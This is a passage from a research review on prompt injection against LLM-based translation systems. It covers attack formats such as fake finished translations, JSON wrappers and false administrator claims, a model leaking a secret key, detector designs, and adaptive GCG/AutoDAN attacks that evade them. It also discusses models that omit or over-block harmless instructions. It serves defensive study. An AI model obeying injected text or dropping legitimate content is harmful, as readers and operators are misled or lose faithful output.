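Sun and Miceli-Barone tested six families of models (T5, FLAN-T5, GPT-3, InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 2-chat), with 61 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger models generally translated ordinary questions better, but this pattern did not hold consistently with the inserted request. From English into German and French, GPT-3 and InstructGPT performed best at the second or third of four sizes, and the largest models did far worse. Two later OpenAI models of the same size as the largest did not show this decline. Sun and Miceli-Barone think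 training on computer code, or on following instructions, may have helped these later models identify which task to perform.

Including a worked example in the prompt made a large difference for Llama 2. Given only an instruction to translate, larger models failed more often than smaller ones, but performance mostly improved with size when the prompt also included one sentence with its translation. The example probably makes it clearer that the next piece of text also needs translating. But Llama 2-chat translated ordinary questions less well with the example than without it, possibly because its training in following instructions had interfered with its ability to learn from examples.

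Some of the apparent successes were also failures. Without an example, Llama 2 often repeated English questions instead of translating them, and these outputs passed the automatic test because it only required a question mark at the end. Sun and Miceli-Barone noticed this from BLEU scores below 10 and excluded those results from their conclusions about model size.

### Why BLEU misses a hijacked translation

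BLEU can reveal that a model has repeated the source in the wrong language, but it is poor at distinguishing a translated question from an answer, because an answer often reuses whole phrases from the question. Sun and Miceli-Barone give this example:

| | Text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive? | Not applicable |
| Correct translation | What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness? | 23 |
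| Hijacked output | No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive. | 39 |

The hijacked output contains the last six words of the reference in order. The correct translation uses "films" and "offensiveness" instead, and BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. The gap between the scores depends on the settings, since the standard formula gives about 44 and 45 for these sentences as printed. Either way, the score doesn't show that the model has answered the question instead of translating it.

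Translation quality on ordinary text also only weakly predicts how well a system resists injected instructions. In a later test of systems from a 2024 competition, BLEU on clean questions explained only about 14% of the variation in a combined measure of successful attacks. Systems with higher BLEU scores tended to be slightly more resistant.

### The WMT 2024 test suite

Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) reported that later test in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*. They extended their experiment to all the language pairs in the general translation task of WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose competition compares systems on the same texts. They submitted the TruthfulQA questions without an attack and in five attack formats.

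The direct attack asks the system to answer instead of translating. Two other formats imitate a finished translation and then present the question as a new task, and one of these also includes an example question and answer. The last two formats put the same material into JSON, which programs use to exchange data. The idea is that a service may treat the attacker's text as part of the structure of its own prompt.

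The researchers divided the systems into four groups: general language models, language models fine-tuned for translation, anonymous online services, and other systems, which included encoder-decoder translation models and some of unknown design. GPT-4o mini classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the share it classified as answers.

| Text submitted | General models | Translation-tuned models | Online services | Other systems |
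|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 6% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Direct attack | 46% | 26% | 14% | 22% |
| Imitated translation | 39% | 31% | 32% | 30% |
| Imitated translation, with example | 36% | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Imitated translation in JSON | 13% | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Imitated translation in JSON, with example | 22% | 10% | 6% | 14% |

Under the direct attack, translation-tuned models gave far fewer answers than general models. But the advantage of both translation-tuned models and online services shrank when the attack imitated a finished translation. Testing only the direct attack would have made specialised systems look much safer than they are.

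A low share of answers doesn't necessarily mean that a system translated correctly. It may have output nonsense, which is as useless to the reader as it is to an attacker who wants a particular answer. Under the direct attack, the "other" group gave fewer answers than the translation-tuned models, but it also produced fewer translations (40% of outputs compared with 65%). Another 38% of its outputs were neither translations nor answers. This group included weak systems, and even for clean questions, almost a third of its outputs were neither.

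The judge probably also made mistakes. It classified 6–7% of outputs from clean questions as answers in every group, although encoder-decoder translation models are not trained to answer questions. Under the direct attack, about 95% of the outputs from translation-tuned models ended in a question mark and virtually all were in the right language, yet the judge classified 26% of them as answers. It may have misclassified some correct translations because the source text contained a request for an answer.

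Judged by the question mark instead, 38% of outputs from general models failed under the direct attack, compared with 5% for translation-tuned models and 6% for online services. This test has its own weaknesses. The general models did worst of these three groups on both measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure.

The comparison suggests that specialisation helps, but it can't show how much, because the groups differed in more than their training. The organisers gave the general models four worked examples in each prompt, while the competition teams used their own methods. The systems also varied in size and did not all cover the same languages. The online services may use encoder-decoder models, language models or additional filters, so their strong results under the direct attack can't be credited to any particular design.

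### Whether English makes attacks stronger

Sun and Miceli-Barone had also found that models were more likely to fail when the source text was in English. The table shows how many outputs ended in a question mark, averaged across the models they tested.

| Direction | Ordinary questions | With the injected request |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
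| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% |

The researchers' explanation is that a question distracts a model more from translating when it is in the language the model knows best. However, most of the difference was present without an attack. The injected request lowered the score by about 25 points for English to German, 28 for German to English, and 19 in both directions for French. The averages also aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers tested the T5 and FLAN-T5 families only on translation from English.

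In the WMT test suite, Miceli-Barone and Sun examined the effect more directly by submitting the attacks in both the source language and English to systems that translate from Czech to Ukrainian and from Japanese to Chinese. English was not consistently more dangerous. With the direct attack, it lowered the share of answers by 23 percentage points for general models but raised it by 17 points for online services and 16 for translation-tuned models.

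Later evidence is also mixed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that 74% of the English attack texts it tested worked less well on Gemini 2.0 after translation into German, Spanish, French or Chinese. Some loss was to be expected, because the attack method had searched for texts that worked in English. Some of the weaker texts became more effective after translation, with the largest improvement in Chinese. In the Google Translate tests, only English instructions worked, but they followed a question in another language. Testers should therefore try instructions in English, the source language and the target language.

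### Whether training for one task protects a model

Fine-tuning for translation may leave much of a model's earlier training intact. The defence JATMO ("Jack of All Trades, Master of One") tries to avoid this by starting from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions as chat models have. The developer fine-tunes it on inputs and outputs for a single task, with no instructions in the data, so it should treat everything it receives as material for that task.

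Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested this approach on summarising product reviews. They fine-tuned three base models on 1,500 examples, each with three reviews and a summary. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already followed instructions, on the same data.

The researchers then adapted HOUYI, an automated attack tool that combines and varies injected instructions. They used 72 attacks to try to make the model add a particular word to its summary, and another 72 to try to make it reveal the date. ROUGE-L, in the last column, measures how closely the summaries match the reference summaries.

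| Model | Starting point | Successful attacks | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Base model | 14 of 144 (10%) | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Base model | 16 of 144 (11%) | 0.33 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | Base model | 36 of 144 (25%) | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Followed instructions | 144 of 144 (100%) | 0.88 |

The JATMO models resisted most attacks, but none was immune. Base models are trained on many tutorials and other texts in which a command is followed by its result, so they may still respond to words such as "append" or "rewrite". Some successful attacks mixed languages, and others used programming terms that made the model write code. Mixed-language attacks are a particular concern for translation, where unfamiliar and mixed text is normal input.

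Examples of a single task did not stop GPT-3.5 from following injected instructions, which is a warning for developers who fine-tune a chat model for translation. But GPT-3.5 is also a different, much larger model, so the gap between 10–25% and 100% doesn't measure the benefit of JATMO alone. Comparing base and chat versions of the same model would have been fairer.

Suri and McCrae also observed that models with better summaries were easier to hijack. They tested only four models, and GPT-3.5's score was probably inflated because it had written the reference summaries. The pattern is still plausible, since a small model may resist an instruction simply because it can't interpret it. A developer should retest resistance after improving a translator, even if the training data has not changed.

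A faithful translation has to include an injected instruction, whereas a summary can leave it out without harming the reader. The experiment measured whether the models obeyed such instructions, so it offers no direct evidence about whether a JATMO translator would translate the attacker's text correctly.

The experiment and the WMT results together support specialisation as a partial defence. Its strongest form is a model that never learned to follow instructions, such as an encoder-decoder translation model. An operator can keep such a model as a fallback for when a language model behaves suspiciously, though its translations may be less fluent and less sensitive to context.

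### Newer models can obey or omit an instruction

Tests from 2026 cover newer systems. *BASIS* examines the wording of prompts and includes translation into Chinese. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compare models and training methods. They point out that attack success rates can miss a second kind of failure, in which a model avoids obeying an instruction by leaving it out of the translation.

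Honest texts often contain instructions. An email may include a request to confirm a delivery, and a contract may require a tenant to leave by a certain date. A model that drops such a sentence because it looks suspicious has mistranslated the text.

To distinguish the possible outcomes, Hermon and colleagues inserted questions with distinctive answers into 1,168 texts. For example, the answer to a question about a university's location could be the name of a state. If the answer appears in the output, the model has obeyed the question. If not, the tester can check whether the output resembles a correct result that includes the question or one that leaves it out. The tasks were translation, editing, extracting names and counting items. The 278 translation examples were from English into Spanish, Portuguese, German, French and Italian.

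The table combines the results for all four tasks. The models were current in the first half of 2026 or somewhat older. ASIDE, introduced earlier, represents instructions and data differently inside the model. DefensiveTokens adds a few optimised tokens to the prompt, and SecAlign trains the model to prefer the operator's task to an injected one.

| Model and defence | Obeyed the question | Left the question out |
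|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 38.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% |

Newer commercial models still obeyed many of the inserted questions, and the most resistant one in the table omitted nearly a third of the questions. All the defences greatly reduced obedience but increased omissions. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens had almost the same attack success rate, but DefensiveTokens caused about twice as many omissions. Of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B obeyed without a defence, the model correctly treated 54% as data with SecAlign and 27% with DefensiveTokens.

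Using a larger model did not solve the problem. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model obeyed instructions slightly more often than the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger Claude models obeyed less but omitted more. Giving models more time to reason before answering reduced obedience by an average of 12.6 percentage points at the highest setting, with almost no change in omissions.

In the translation task, 23.7% of outputs contained the answer to the inserted question, averaged across the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting. In another 53.0%, the model translated the question without answering it. Models answered the question more often when it came at the end of the text than at the beginning, by 11.5 percentage points. An editor might therefore check the last lines of a document especially carefully, but an attacker can easily put the question elsewhere.

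### Rewarding faithful translation of instructions

SecAlign's training compares an output that follows the operator's task with one that follows the injected instruction. Leaving the instruction out can count as the better of the two, so the training doesn't necessarily teach the model to translate it. Hermon and colleagues tried to correct this with an explicit ranking:

translating the instruction > leaving it out > obeying it

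They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input. If p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an output, and p₀ is the probability from the model before this training, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the preference. The loss falls when the model makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one.

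The team started from the 8-billion-parameter model with SecAlign and built 2,894 pairs of outputs from 754 examples of counting, extraction and translation. Some pairs used prepared correct answers. Others used the model's own outputs where it had handled the question correctly, to avoid changing its style unnecessarily.

| Test | Version | Obeyed | Left out | Treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
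| 141 new examples of the trained tasks | SecAlign | 0.0% | 17.7% | 73.8% |
| | With further training | 0.0% | 9.2% | 83.0% |
| 273 editing examples | SecAlign | 1.1% | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| | With further training | 0.7% | 16.8% | 80.6% |

The improvement on editing is encouraging because the training contained no editing examples. Editing also requires the model to follow the operator's request while preserving the instructions in the document. The result suggests that a model can learn to treat the request and the document's instructions differently, without ignoring instructions in general.

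A translation developer could apply the same approach by adding emails, manuals, legal orders and dialogue that contain commands to the training data, each with a faithful translation. The collection should include harmless commands as well as hostile ones, or the model may learn to treat commands as suspicious. It should also vary the language and position of the commands, since both affected the results of the earlier tests.

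This defence is promising but still unproven. The 141 new examples mixed translation with two other tasks. The team used the same kind of inserted question in training and testing, and fixed the questions in advance. An attacker who could see the translations and revise the wording might still find an instruction that the model obeys.

### Translators that are supposed to follow instructions

Customers increasingly want a translator to obey at least some instructions. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that the competition would give systems requests about formality, terminology, style and the handling of structured text such as JSON. Systems could ignore these requests, but evaluators would count that as a translation error. Developers therefore have an incentive to preserve a model's ability to follow instructions, which specialised training can weaken.

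*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a competition entry, a 14-billion-parameter model that became strong at translation but remained weaker at following detailed requests. Its developers then trained it further with on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own outputs and learns from a stronger model's predictions. On the competition's test sets, a language model judge rated the finished system 4.49 out of 5 for following instructions and 4.71 for translation quality.

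Such instructions can make translations much more useful. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, gave Gemma models descriptions of the intended audience and tone. In the five languages they studied most closely, the larger models' translations improved by an average of 10.2 points out of 100 for suitability and 2.6 for overall quality. For example, the French translation of a message to a friend used casual language instead of the formal word for "you".

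But the same legitimate requests sometimes stopped the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version from translating correctly. The share of its outputs in the wrong language or with no translation rose from 2.4–7.5% to 4.8–45.5%, depending on the language. Most of these outputs were in the wrong language, but some answered a question in the source. Training the small model on translations by the 27-billion-parameter version reduced these failures from 16.5% to zero for Ukrainian and from 45.5% to 4.0% for Javanese. An operator's legitimate request can therefore produce output that looks like the result of an attack, especially with a small model and a less common language.

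Models that concentrate on translation can have the opposite problem of ignoring instructions they should follow. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, the translation-tuned Tower-7B model largely ignored guidelines about how to translate user-written text. The guidelines improved its COMET score by at most 0.6 points and changed its wording little. This may also make injected instructions less effective, but a customer who asked for a particular style would see it as a defect.

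In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) studied how this loss occurs by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. Translation quality rose slightly, from 86 to 87 on COMET, but the model became worse at following requests for a particular level of formality or grammatical gender. In one example, it used the informal Spanish "you" when asked for a formal translation.

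The team tried elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the parameters that matter most for a model's earlier abilities. Scores on general tests fell by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 11.0 after ordinary fine-tuning, but control of formality and gender was about as poor with either method. Of the methods tested on this model, only adding examples of formality and gender control to the training data preserved those abilities, and the benefit did not carry over to differently worded prompts for the same task.

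That narrowness is a drawback for a customer who wants to phrase requests freely. It could help security if the model responds only to a short list of approved controls, though Scholz and colleagues did not study attacks. An attacker who knew the approved wording could still copy it into the source text, for example by writing a product review that includes the exact words a customer would use to request an enthusiastic translation.

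A safer design would keep these controls out of the ordinary text. Scholz and colleagues note that conventional translation models can use special labels for attributes such as politeness and gender. A service could offer formality as a menu setting, convert the user's choice into a reserved token, and remove any copy of that token from the source text. The model would still need training to treat the rest of the input as text to translate. This approach suits formality, gender and length, but it can't handle the detailed descriptions of audience and purpose that Merx and colleagues found useful.

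## Prompt wording and injection detectors

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt around the source text, or screen each text for injected instructions before translating it. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their four tasks were English-to-Chinese translation, sentiment classification, summarisation and reading comprehension.

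The dataset for each task had 2,000 clean texts and 2,000 attacked ones, with a quarter of each kept for testing. Each attacked text was followed by a command to output a particular phrase and nothing else. Some commands were plain requests, while others included a false claim that the task was finished or that an administrator had cancelled it. An attack succeeded if the model followed the command instead of doing its task.

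### Six prompts for one task

The researchers wrote six prompts per task, each adding one feature to the last. These are the translation prompts.

| Level | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | A request for a Chinese translation and nothing else, in the same message as the source text |
| 1 | The request moves to the system message, a separate slot for the operator's instructions |
| 2 | Tags mark where the source text begins and ends |
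| 3 | The word "Translation:" follows the source text, as a cue to begin |
| 4 | A reminder after the source text repeats the request |
| 5 | A warning tells the model to treat everything between the tags as text to translate and to carry out no commands in it |

To compare prompts, Qin and colleagues used an instruction robustness score. A small classifier estimates the probability p that the model will obey the command in each attacked text, and then

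robustness score = 1 − average p over all attacked texts

A score of 0.8 means that the classifier predicts about 20% of the attacks will succeed. Across 144 combinations of model, task and prompt, ranking by this score was almost exactly the reverse of ranking by the actual success rate (a correlation of −0.99). But the classifier was trained on attacks against all six prompts, so this doesn't show that its scores would be accurate for a new one. An operator with a new prompt would learn more from running some attacks and counting the successes.

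The table gives scores averaged over the four tasks.

| Level | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion | Average of all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.420 | 0.355 | 0.206 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.287 | 0.184 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.452 | 0.390 | 0.452 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.510 | 0.455 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.770 | 0.748 | 0.702 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 0.814 | 0.837 | 0.747 |

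Moving the translation request to the system message helped none of the six models and made four of them weaker. A likely reason is that the user's message then contains only the source text, so the attacker's command at the end looks like something the user wants.

Tags were unreliable on their own. Level 2 raised the score over the bare prompt by 0.18 for the largest Qwen3 model but by less than 0.02 for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and lowered it for the smallest Qwen3 model. Tags are only more tokens in the prompt, so they don't enforce a boundary.

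Repeating the request after the text produced by far the largest gain. Without this reminder, the attacker's command was the last instruction the model read, so the experiment can't show how much a reminder helps against a command placed earlier in the text. However, Hermon and colleagues found that commands at the end were the most dangerous in translation.

Larger Qwen3 models were weaker than smaller ones under the bare prompt but stronger under the full one. Qin and colleagues suggest that both results come from skill at following instructions, which makes a model obey an attacker's command if the prompt gives it no reason to refuse, but also makes it obey a clear warning. Size was not the only influence, since the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had the highest score under the bare prompt.

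### Why translation gained least

Translation was the least robust of the four tasks. Its average score rose only from 0.265 with the bare prompt to 0.487 with the full one, so the classifier's predicted success rate for attacks was still about half. The score for reading comprehension rose from 0.622 to 0.831.

The table gives the number of attacks, out of 500, that the largest Qwen3 model resisted, and shows where translation did worse.

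| Level | Translation | Summarisation | Sentiment | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 1 | 42 | 238 |
| 1 | 38 | 2 | 19 | 259 |
| 2 | 141 | 10 | 157 | 420 |
| 3 | 206 | 133 | 121 | 357 |
| 4 | 313 | 366 | 475 | 450 |
| 5 | 310 | 469 | 499 | 482 |

With the bare prompt, this model did worse on summarisation and sentiment than on translation. The reminder helped translation less than it helped the other two tasks, and the explicit warning did not help translation at all, so translation ended up last.

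One likely cause is that a model translating a text can't skip the hostile sentence. Hermon and colleagues propose this explanation for a similar pattern in their tests, where models obeyed inserted questions in 37.2% of editing tasks and 23.7% of translations, compared with 10.7% of name-extraction tasks.

How the researchers counted successes may also have contributed. About 20 of the 98 phrases the attacks were meant to produce are codes, numbers or status messages, which a correct translation might leave unchanged. If the automatic check tested only whether the phrase appeared, it would have counted some faithful translations as successful attacks.

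The full prompt tells the model to translate everything between the tags, but its reminder ends with an instruction to ignore any instructions there. A model could comply by leaving those sentences out, and Qin and colleagues would have counted that as resisting the attack. A reminder to translate commands like any other sentence would avoid the contradiction, but they did not test one.

Even that wording can fail. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes a test in which the operator gave Qwen3.6, a newer model, a secret key and told it to translate a text into Spanish, including any adversarial parts. The text contained an instruction to reveal the key, and the model did so.

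### How detectors work

Since no prompt stopped every attack, an operator may want to identify hostile texts as well. There are four main kinds of detector.

Text classifiers are small models trained on examples of injections and harmless text. Two widely used ones are Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from ProtectAI. These classifiers are fast and work with rented models, but the score they give a text doesn't depend on which model will translate it or how strong the prompt is.

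An operator can instead ask a second language model whether the text contains an injected instruction. This requires another model call, and an attacker can try to manipulate the second model too, because it reads the same hostile text.

A known-answer check tests whether untrusted text diverts the model from a simple task. The operator asks the model to repeat a key, such as "hello", and adds the text after the request. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains a competing instruction.

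In translation, this check had a ROC AUC of 0.957 with Gemma 2 and 0.966 with Mistral Nemo, but 0.475 with Llama 3.1 and 0.5, no better than guessing, with all three Qwen3 models. Qin and colleagues attribute the low scores to resistance to injection, because a resistant model repeats the key whether or not there is an attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest Qwen3 model followed 443 of the 500 attacks on the bare translation prompt. A model can evidently repeat the key despite an attack and still follow the same kind of command while translating.

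The fourth kind of detector monitors the model's internal computations as it processes the prompt. A language model has many attention heads, each of which assigns weights that sum to 1 across the tokens processed so far. A token's weight determines how much it contributes to that head's output. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) examined the weights at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. They found that in some heads, an injected command drew weight away from the operator's instruction.

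### The attention ratio

The detector in *BASIS* measures this shift with a ratio for each head:

attention ratio = weight on instruction / (weight on instruction + weight on source text)

The ratio excludes tokens that only mark the conversation's structure. In this invented example, one attention head processes a hotel review with and without an injected command.

| Text | Weight on structural tokens | Weight on instruction | Weight on source text | Attention ratio |
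|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80 |
| Review with a command | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30 |

Attention Tracker averages its scores over a selected group of heads and flags a text if the average is low. To select the heads, Hung and colleagues used 30 random sentences, with and without a simple attack, and kept the heads that separated the two groups most clearly.

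BASIS learns how much importance to give each head. Its classifier, known as a linear probe, calculates

p = σ(b + w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + …)

where ρ is the attention ratio of each head, training sets b and the weights w, and σ, as before, gives a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe used only the head in the example, with b = 5 and w = −10. The ordinary review would give σ(5 − 8), or about 0.05, and the attacked one σ(5 − 3), or about 0.88.

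BASIS uses an existence probe to estimate whether a text contains an injection and a breach probe to estimate whether the model will obey it. It blocks the text only if both estimates exceed their thresholds. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the existence probe used about 10 attention heads and the breach probe used between 100 and 300, which suggests that obedience is harder to detect from the model's attention than the presence of an injection.

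The probes add very little computation, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. But the operator needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most rented models, and has to train new probes for each combination of model and task.

### How well they find injections

The table shows detection results for translation, averaged over the six prompts. The last three rows depend on the model, here the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

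| Detector | ROC AUC | Clean texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.915 | 73.8% | 0% |
| ProtectAI | 0.992 | 0.8% | 23.8% |
| Second language model | 0.995 | 0.2% | 6.0% |
| Known-answer check | 0.500 | 100% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 1.000 | 0% | 0.2% |
| BASIS, existence probe | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |

PromptGuard caught every attack but would also have blocked almost three-quarters of the clean texts. ProtectAI instead missed nearly a quarter of the attacks. The existence probe did almost as well on the other five models, missing at most 0.5% of attacks and flagging at most 0.1% of clean texts.

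These near-perfect results probably reflect the design of the test more than how well the probes would work on real traffic. All the attacks ended with the same short demand to output nothing else. Qin and colleagues trained probes on one kind of attack and found that they detected the other five perfectly, but a probe could have done that by responding to the shared ending. The clean texts were ordinary news, so the probes did not have to distinguish hostile commands from harmless ones. Zero false alarms among 500 clean test texts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million clean texts.

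Attention Tracker, which matched BASIS here, did much worse in two later studies. In one, Gupta and Tembey tested it on a more varied set of 2,000 attacks per model, including some they had strengthened after the model resisted the original version. Attention Tracker's ROC AUC was 0.794 for Qwen3.6 and 0.707 for Gemma 4.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that the attention-based detector performed about as well as guessing for most models on AgentDojo, a test in which software agents read long, structured data such as bank records. They used only 51 examples from that test, but the result suggests that the detector may also be unreliable for services that translate whole web pages, which are longer than the translation texts in *BASIS*. Their own version, which learns a weight for each head, did better on agent data, but it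 still did poorly on AgentDojo when they trained it on other datasets. Neither study tested BASIS itself.

### Predicting whether the model will obey

A detector can identify a command correctly and still be wrong to block the text, if the model would have translated it properly. Qin and colleagues measured this over-refusal as the share of resisted attacks that a detector blocks. With the full prompt and no detector, the largest Qwen3 model resisted 310 of the 500 attacks on translation, so 38% succeeded. The table shows the results with a detector added.

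| Detector | Attacks that still succeeded | Resisted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI | 10.0% | 77.7% |
| Second language model | 2.2% | 93.9% |
| PromptGuard or Attention Tracker | 0% | 100% |
| BASIS, existence probe only | 0% | 100% |
| BASIS, both probes | 10.0% | 38.4% |

BASIS let through as many successful attacks as ProtectAI but blocked half as many texts unnecessarily. It blocked 119 of the 310 texts that the model could have handled and 140 of the 190 that it could not. Of the 241 texts it let through, 50 led the model to obey the attacker. The stricter detectors would let through fewer successful attacks but would reject almost every text that contains a command.

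With the other five prompts, the BASIS detector blocked 22–37% of the resisted attacks on translation, and 6–19% of all attacks still succeeded. It did far better on sentiment classification with the full prompt, blocking 0.8% of resisted attacks and letting no successful ones through.

The breach probe performed worst on translation, with an average ROC AUC of 0.919 across the six models, compared with 0.982 for sentiment. The lowest ROC AUC among the 24 combinations of model and task was 0.851, for the largest model. Averaged over models and prompts, BASIS caught 92.3% of the successful attacks on translation and blocked 30.7% of those the models resisted.

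A separate probe for obedience is still worthwhile. When Qin and colleagues tried to predict which attacks would succeed, the existence probe's score had a ROC AUC of only 0.707 over all tasks, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

Gupta and Tembey found a similar distinction among other detectors. Attention Tracker separated successful attacks from harmless text well (0.949 for Qwen3.6 and 0.887 for Gemma 4) but did poorly on failed attacks (0.691 and 0.636). PIShield, which is trained to recognise injections, was better at detecting failed attacks (0.898 and 0.980) than successful ones (0.637 and 0.821). An operator who relied on PIShield would therefore tend to block the attacks that did least harm. PIShield may do better on failed attacks because an obvious attack is easy for both the detector and the model to recognise.

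### Why blocking is costly in translation

A detector that blocks a text because it contains one command also blocks the rest of it. The text may be a software manual, an email asking a colleague to ignore the previous message, or an article about prompt injection that quotes a complete attack.

Text classifiers have often reacted to single words. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The four open classifiers they tested each accepted fewer than 60% of these sentences. Two other products accepted far more but missed more real attacks.

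Some newer classifiers raise fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on the same sentences, grouped by how many of the suspicious words each contains. IBM's Granite classifier flagged 1.8% of sentences with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.5%, and the study's own classifier flagged none. These are general safety classifiers, so a low rate of false alarms doesn't show that they would catch an injection. The sentences are also easier to classify than an article that quotes a real attack, where the suspicious words do form a command to a language model.

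Even without a detector, a model may drop such quotations. Across their four tasks, Hermon and colleagues found that models left out 10.7% of plain questions but 27.8% of questions accompanied by an order to disregard earlier instructions. An article about prompt injection contains many such orders.

Harmless text can also cause damage if the model responds to it instead of translating it. In one of Hermon and colleagues' examples, a passage about United Nations development goals contains a question asking what a group of crows is called. A model that answers the question outputs the word "murder".

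Hermon and colleagues offer a rule for deciding when to filter out a suspicious passage. If α is the probability that processing it is unsafe, the operator should filter when

α > cost of losing the passage / (cost of losing the passage + cost of a hijack)

The threshold is 0.8 if losing a passage is four times as bad as a hijack, and 0.1 if a hijack is nine times as bad as losing a passage. They expect translation to need a high threshold, which makes sense for a novel or a news article. But a service that translates medicine leaflets might consider a wrong dose much worse than a missing translation. In either case, α should reflect whether the model will obey the command, so a breach probe is more useful here than an existence probe.

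The rule assumes the operator can only process the passage or drop it. If the service sends flagged texts to a fallback encoder-decoder model instead, a false alarm lowers translation quality somewhat, but the reader still receives the whole text.

Some models also handle embedded questions well enough that blocking is less necessary. In Hermon and colleagues' translation results, letting a model reason before it answers has a large effect. Each cell compares the lowest reasoning setting with the high one.

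| Model | Answered the embedded question | Left the question out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16.9% → 3.6% | 19.1% → 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% → 8.3% | 7.2% → 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.1% → 14.0% | 43.5% → 39.6% |

More reasoning takes more time and money, and its benefit varied widely. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning translated the question in 94.6% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 54.7%. An operator can test this on a sample of manuals and emails before deciding whether a detector's benefits justify its false alarms.

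### An attacker who knows the detector

Qin and colleagues also tested BASIS against attackers who could see its scores. The test used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a sentiment classification task and the level 3 prompt, which has tags and an output cue but no reminder or warning.

The attackers used two methods, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG uses gradients to choose tokens to add to the text, much like the gradient search described earlier for encoder-decoder models. AutoDAN repeatedly varies readable instructions and keeps the best. With each method, the attackers tried to make the model obey while lowering the score of one of the two probes, since BASIS lets a text through if either score is low.

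| Attack | Probe targeted | Success without BASIS | Successful attacks that BASIS blocked | Success with BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | None | 10.0% | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| GCG | Breach | 90.0% | 73.3% | 24.0% |
| AutoDAN | Breach | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GCG | Existence | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Existence | 98.0% | 100% | 0% |

In the worst case, GCG against the breach probe, 12 of 50 attacks (24%) succeeded, 40 times the rate for ordinary attacks. BASIS stopped the other three adaptive attacks completely, which suggests that the existence probe in particular is hard to evade with these methods. Each adaptive test used only 50 samples, so all four results are rough estimates.

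In the column for success without BASIS, the prompt held ordinary attacks to a 10% success rate, but optimised attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time. The robustness scores for the six prompts all come from fixed attacks, so they may greatly overstate how well a prompt holds up against an attacker who keeps revising the text. The reminder and the warning might have helped, but the researchers did not include them in this test.

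BASIS was not tested against adaptive attacks on translation either. It would probably do worse there than on sentiment, because the breach probe is already less accurate on translation. For the same model, the probe's ROC AUC was 0.932 on translation and 0.986 on sentiment.

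## Filtering the output, and what filtering costs

When an injected instruction gets past both the prompt and the detector, the last defence is an output filter, which has to tell bad translations from good ones. The earliest such filters for neural translation looked only for toxicity.

### Repeating the search without the toxic word

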